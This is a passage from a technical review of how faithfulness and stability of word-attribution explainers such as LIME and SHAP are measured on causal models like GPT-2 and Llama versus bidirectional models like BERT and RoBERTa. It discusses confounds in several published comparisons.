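where $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the intact and altered texts, and $\Delta_0$ is that distance when every vector is zero. The comprehensiveness version removes tokens with a probability equal to their scores and reports $\Delta/\Delta_0$. High values are good for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

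A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words in the sufficiency test, whether or not it ranks them well. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, while six established methods kept between 8 and 21. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than all six methods, which ranged from 0.032 to 0.089.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$. Scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01 keep 1.16 of four words on average. With $\alpha=0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which keep 1.8 words on average and leave the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan then test each method at targets from 5% to 95% and use the area under the resulting curve as its final score.

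With this control, random scores ranked last on average sufficiency across five datasets for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Comprehensiveness remained less informative, since random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. On SST-2 with Llama, most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when at least half the words remained.

Huang and Chan also ran a version that reuses the attention weights from the intact text. Blanking a token then removes its content but cannot shift attention to other tokens. Such shifts may cause problems on models with strong attention sinks. Random scores again came last on sufficiency for both models.

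Their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness in the main test, but they chose its number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures. They did not test LIME or KernelSHAP. Their finding still matters for LIME because Zhao and Shan's comparison used the uncorrected measures, so ReAGent's large lead may partly reflect how many words each method kept.

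### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison of a causal and a bidirectional model should start with classifiers of similar size and accuracy. BERT, with 110 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million, are close enough. Accuracy matters because a poor classifier may not rely consistently on any words. In the ERASER experiments with a weak classifier of medical articles, comprehensiveness was 0.006 for LIME and −0.001 for random scores, which leaves little to compare. Limits can also differ between two copies of the same architecture trained from different random seeds, so it would be better to test several copies of each model.

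Both models should then receive the same texts, with scores for whole words. Otherwise, removing 10% of the tokens can remove different amounts of text, because the models split words differently. Lu and Ma used only texts that tokenization left unchanged, so each word was one token. This restricted the test to short, simple texts, and their final sets for BERT and RoBERTa still differed in size.

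The replacement rule is the hardest condition to match, since the same rule can produce inputs that resemble one model's training data but not the other's. A study could compute the scores by deleting words and test them by hiding words from attention, then swap the two rules. If the architecture that scores better changes with the rule, the difference in scores reflects the rule rather than the architecture. The study should use the same number of model outputs per word for both models, then repeat the test with several times that number to check whether sampling error explains a poor result.

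The output scale also affects whether scores can be compared across models. Because probabilities change little near 0 and 1, words can seem less important for a more confident classifier. Log odds avoid this problem, but their spread also varies between models, so the scores still need to be rescaled by each model's attainable range.

Each model needs its own random baseline. In the ERASER results, LIME's sufficiency on SNLI sentence pairs was 0.389, where lower is better. Random scores on the same pairs got 0.487, so LIME had found useful words. Random scores on film reviews got 0.330, and comparing LIME's result with that baseline would make it look worse than random.

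## What comparisons across BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2 style models show

On film reviews, LIME scored almost ten times worse on GPT-2 than on BERT, which is the most striking sign that an explainer can fail on a causal model. SHAP's score declined much less, which suggests that the failure is specific to LIME. The classifiers differed in more than their attention pattern, so the contrast needs checking against the other results of Leemann and colleagues.

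### LIME's gap on GPT-2

The test behind these scores is labeled deletion in the table's caption, but an appendix identifies it as insertion. The scores measure the area over the insertion curve, so lower is better. The appendix also includes a deletion test, where higher is better, on the same IMDB film reviews, and both tests on Yelp restaurant reviews. LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 samples per explanation.

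| Test | Good value | LIME, BERT | LIME, DistilBERT | LIME, GPT-2 | SHAP, BERT | SHAP, DistilBERT | SHAP, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB insertion | Low | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.230 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| IMDB deletion | High | 0.875 | 0.838 | 0.479 | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.859 |
| Yelp insertion | Low | 0.017 | 0.014 | 0.129 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Yelp deletion | High | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.444 | 0.859 | 0.854 | 0.849 |

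LIME does much worse on GPT-2 in all four tests, while SHAP's scores hardly change. SHAP's deletion scores for BERT and GPT-2 differ by 0.022 on IMDB and 0.010 on Yelp. Each score has a standard error of 0.011 to 0.015, so both differences could easily be chance.

Accuracy is a confound on IMDB, where GPT-2 classified 74% of the test reviews correctly and BERT 90%. But on Yelp, both models reached 88% and LIME's gap remained. SHAP also did well on the less accurate GPT-2 model, so that model's predictions depended on identifiable words.

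Raw AOPC scores are not comparable across models, but comparing LIME with SHAP on the same model avoids most of that problem. In the IMDB deletion test, LIME scores 0.006 lower than SHAP on BERT and 0.380 lower on GPT-2. On Yelp, the gap is 0.062 on BERT and 0.405 on GPT-2. SHAP's score of 0.859 for GPT-2 on IMDB also shows that a much better ranking than LIME's was possible.

Integrated gradients, unlike some other methods, did better on GPT-2 than on BERT in the IMDB deletion test, scoring 0.289 compared with 0.084, although both scores are poor. Which of the two architectures scores better can therefore depend on the explainer.

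The models were also small. Leemann and colleagues trained two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 for IMDB and six-layer versions for Yelp, on 5,000 reviews each. Their results varied little with depth but may not carry over to the standard 12-layer GPT-2. The attention sink that Ran-Milo and colleagues measured in layers 4 to 11 cannot explain LIME's failure on a two-layer model.

### Checking LIME's scores without removing words

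Leemann and colleagues ran two further checks that compare the scores with outside information and never query the model on an altered text.

One check compared LIME and SHAP scores with the weights of a Naive Bayes classifier, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in positive reviews than in negative ones. On IMDB, LIME's scores had a rank correlation with these weights of 0.616 for BERT and 0.213 for GPT-2. For SHAP, the correlations were 0.554 and 0.560. A transformer may rely on different words than Naive Bayes does, but the result suggests that LIME's scores for GPT-2 were already poor before testing.

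The other check used Yelp reviews in which people had marked the relevant words. It measured how often a marked word scored higher than an unmarked one, with 0.5 as chance. LIME reached 0.805 on BERT and 0.632 on GPT-2, while SHAP reached 0.800 and 0.671. On GPT-2, LIME was only slightly behind SHAP here but far behind it on Yelp deletion (0.444 against 0.849).

This check uses the size of each score and ignores its sign. LIME may have found many of the right words on GPT-2 but given some of them the wrong sign. If "dreadful" got a large positive score, for example, it would count as a success in this check but do badly in a deletion test. The human annotations measure plausibility, though, so the contrast is only suggestive evidence of sign errors.

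### Possible causes of LIME's failure

LIME's poor results are unlikely to come from too few samples, because SHAP used the same number and succeeded. The SHAP scores probably come from KernelSHAP, since the paper names that method in its fidelity test and lists the matching SHAP library function in an appendix. LIME worked well on a model that was not a transformer, a small feed-forward network that classified IMDB reviews from word frequencies. On that model, LIME scored 0.948 in the deletion test and SHAP only 0.802.

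Deleting a few words from a review doesn't seem to be the problem either. SLALOM-fidel, which learns from copies with up to five tokens deleted, scored 0.844 on GPT-2 in the IMDB deletion test, close to SHAP's 0.859. Nearly complete copies were therefore informative, at least when the software deleted the tokens outright.

LIME and SHAP may have handled removed words differently. In a timing test with 5,000 samples, LIME took 3.9 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 11.6. Models process shorter texts faster, so the difference would be consistent with LIME deleting words and SHAP replacing them, but the SHAP program may simply be slower.

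If LIME deleted words, its altered copies of the text had very different lengths and would have needed padding. GPT-2 could then have predicted the class from the wrong token. SLALOM-fidel's copies also vary in length, so this error would have to be specific to the LIME code. If LIME instead inserted its placeholder "UNKWORDZ", the meaningless word pieces might have disrupted GPT-2's predictions more than BERT's.

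Both explanations are guesses, but they are easy to test. A researcher could run LIME on the same GPT-2 classifier with SHAP's replacement rule, then run it with one copy per batch to avoid padding. If either change eliminated the gap, the problem would be how LIME's copies were fed to the model. Otherwise, the next step would be to examine how LIME weights the copies.

### How often the top word changes

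Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, found that causal models had an advantage in stability. They edited 200 texts from each of SST-2, AG News and IMDB in 18 ways. The edits swapped or deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted or shuffled words, or translated the text into German and back. Most edits affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words.

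Each word's leave-one-out score is the change in the predicted class's probability when that word is left out. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the highest-scoring word changed after the edit. The experiment covered 64,800 cases across six models. The last column below gives the share of cases in which the predicted class stayed the same.

| Model | Attention | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate, same prediction | Same prediction |
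|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Bidirectional | 110M | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.992 |
| RoBERTa | Bidirectional | 125M | 0.465 | 0.465 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Causal | 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.961 |
| Llama 3.1 | Causal | 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.963 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Causal | 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.1 | Causal | 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.985 |

The top word changed in 47.0% of cases for the bidirectional models and 12.5% for the causal ones. Nearly all of the difference came from edits that damaged the text. Word deletion changed the top word in 83.4% of cases for bidirectional models and 19.8% for causal ones, and shuffling changed it in 69.2% and 22.1%. Synonyms and back-translation changed it in about 3% of cases for bidirectional models and 2% for causal ones.

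Size could account for the whole gap. The smallest causal model has 56 times as many parameters as RoBERTa, and among the causal models the flip rate falls as size grows. A power law through the two Llama models predicts the flip rate of a causal model with 117.5 million parameters, the average size of BERT and RoBERTa:

$$0.150\times\left(\frac{8000}{117.5}\right)^{0.273}\approx 0.47$$

This matches the 0.470 measured for the bidirectional models. The same calculation with the two Qwen models gives 0.51. Extending a line this far from two points is very rough, but it shows that the data can be explained without any effect of architecture. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of architecture and size.

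BERT and RoBERTa used a classification layer, while Qwen and Llama received a fixed prompt and assigned probabilities to the class names. The edits did not change the prompt.

A further doubt is that RoBERTa may never have learned the task. Its predicted class stayed the same on essentially all 10,800 edited texts, including those that had lost a fifth of their words. A good classifier would normally change its prediction on some of them, but one that had not learned the task and gave every text the same class would produce exactly this pattern. Its leave-one-out scores would be tiny fluctuations, so almost any edit could change the top word. Zhang and colleagues don't report the models' accuracy or how they fine-tuned the encoders, so this possibility remains open.

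Very confident models could make explanations look more stable than they are. Suppose Llama gives "positive" a probability of 1.0000 for a review and for every copy with one word missing. All the scores are then zero, and the study's rule for ties picks the leftmost word. The rule picks the same position after most edits, so the explanation appears stable even though the scores don't distinguish between words. Restricting the analysis to unchanged predictions does not remove such cases, and the paper does not report the number of ties.

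The definition of the flip rate may add to this effect, because the formula compares the position of the top word before and after the edit. In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", deleting "plot" moves "superb" from ninth place to eighth, which would count as a flip even if "superb" remained the top word. If the software followed the formula literally, deletion and shuffling would inflate the rate for any model whose top words come late in the text. A model with many ties would not be affected, because its top word would always be the first word in the text.

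LIME appears only in a small additional test on BERT. On 180 SST-2 cases, its flip rate was 0.744, compared with 0.589 for leave-one-out. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the encoder architecture, not the explainer. Testing that conclusion would also require LIME results for Qwen or Llama, since LIME might be just as unstable there.

Zhang and colleagues caution that stability is not faithfulness, yet they recommend large causal models for audits and regulatory compliance. That recommendation needs evidence of faithfulness, which they did not collect in the experiment.

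### Gender gaps in explanation quality

In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) ran LIME and SHAP on BERT, TinyBERT, FairBERTa, RoBERTa-large and GPT-2 to test whether explanations are equally good for texts about men and women. Most of their texts were pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". They also predicted reoffending using COMPAS, a set of criminal records that they converted to text.

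They scored each explanation on seven measures, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For every combination of model, explainer, dataset and measure, they trained and tested five times and counted the runs with a statistically significant gender gap. The totals below combine their detailed results and are out of 140 runs.

| Model | Attention | LIME | SHAP |
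|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Bidirectional | 112 | 109 |
| BERT | Bidirectional | 101 | 111 |
| FairBERTa | Bidirectional | 84 | 96 |
| RoBERTa-large | Bidirectional | 102 | 104 |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 105 | 107 |

GPT-2 falls within the range of the bidirectional models for both explainers. The results show no collapse like LIME's on GPT-2 in the IMDB tests, but the measure could miss one because an explainer that was equally bad for both genders would show no gap. The experiment also used the ferret library, whose default SHAP method is Partition, so it may provide little evidence about KernelSHAP.

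Dhaini and colleagues also trained BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on the same gender-classification sentences. This design is worth copying because it removes differences in pretraining, which confound most other comparisons. LIME showed a significant gender gap in 58 of 70 runs on each model, and SHAP did in 64 on BERT and 61 on GPT-2. A deletion test on models trained this way would give much more direct evidence on whether the causal mask harms explanations.

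The RoBERTa-large results need more caution because the model gave every COMPAS text the same class. LIME showed a gender gap in only 5 of 35 runs on that dataset, compared with 23 each for BERT and GPT-2. Dhaini and colleagues suggest that larger models may reduce such gaps, but LIME has very little to explain when a classifier always predicts the same class.

### Evidence on T5

None of these three experiments included T5. The closest evidence comes from the MExGen tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues. On SQuAD questions, C-LIME scored 3.9 points higher than Partition for Flan-T5-Large and 17.9 points higher for the causal Llama 3.

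The LIME variant therefore had the larger advantage on the causal model, the reverse of the pattern on IMDB and Yelp. But C-LIME and Partition are not standard LIME and KernelSHAP, and the two SQuAD tests measured the change in output differently, so the margins are not directly comparable.

*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) includes question-answering experiments on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Its proposed method traces relevance back through selected attention heads. Because this uses the model's internal calculations, the method can succeed or fail on GPT-2 for reasons that do not apply to LIME or KernelSHAP.

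None of the studies discussed here runs the same test with the same explainer on all four of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. Results can also differ widely within one family, as KernelSHAP's did between GPT-2 and Llama 2 in the Progressive Inference experiments. Comparing one causal model with one bidirectional model therefore cannot show how much of a difference comes from the attention pattern.

| Study | Models | Explainer | Measure | Direction of the difference | Main confound |
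|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leemann and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 | LIME | Insertion and deletion | Much worse on GPT-2 | Possible differences in replacement rule or padding |
| Leemann and colleagues | BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 | SHAP | Insertion and deletion | Little or none | Lower accuracy of GPT-2 on IMDB |
| Zhang and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | Leave-one-out | Stability of the top word | More stable on causal models | Size, prompting and possible ties |
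| Dhaini and colleagues | Four bidirectional models, GPT-2 | LIME and SHAP | Frequency of gender gaps | No clear difference | Overall quality not compared |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Flan-UL2, Llama 3 | C-LIME against Partition | Deletion, for summaries | Varies with the dataset | Size and training |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | Flan-T5-Large, Llama 3 | C-LIME against Partition | Deletion, for answers | C-LIME's lead larger on Llama 3 | Different measures of output change |
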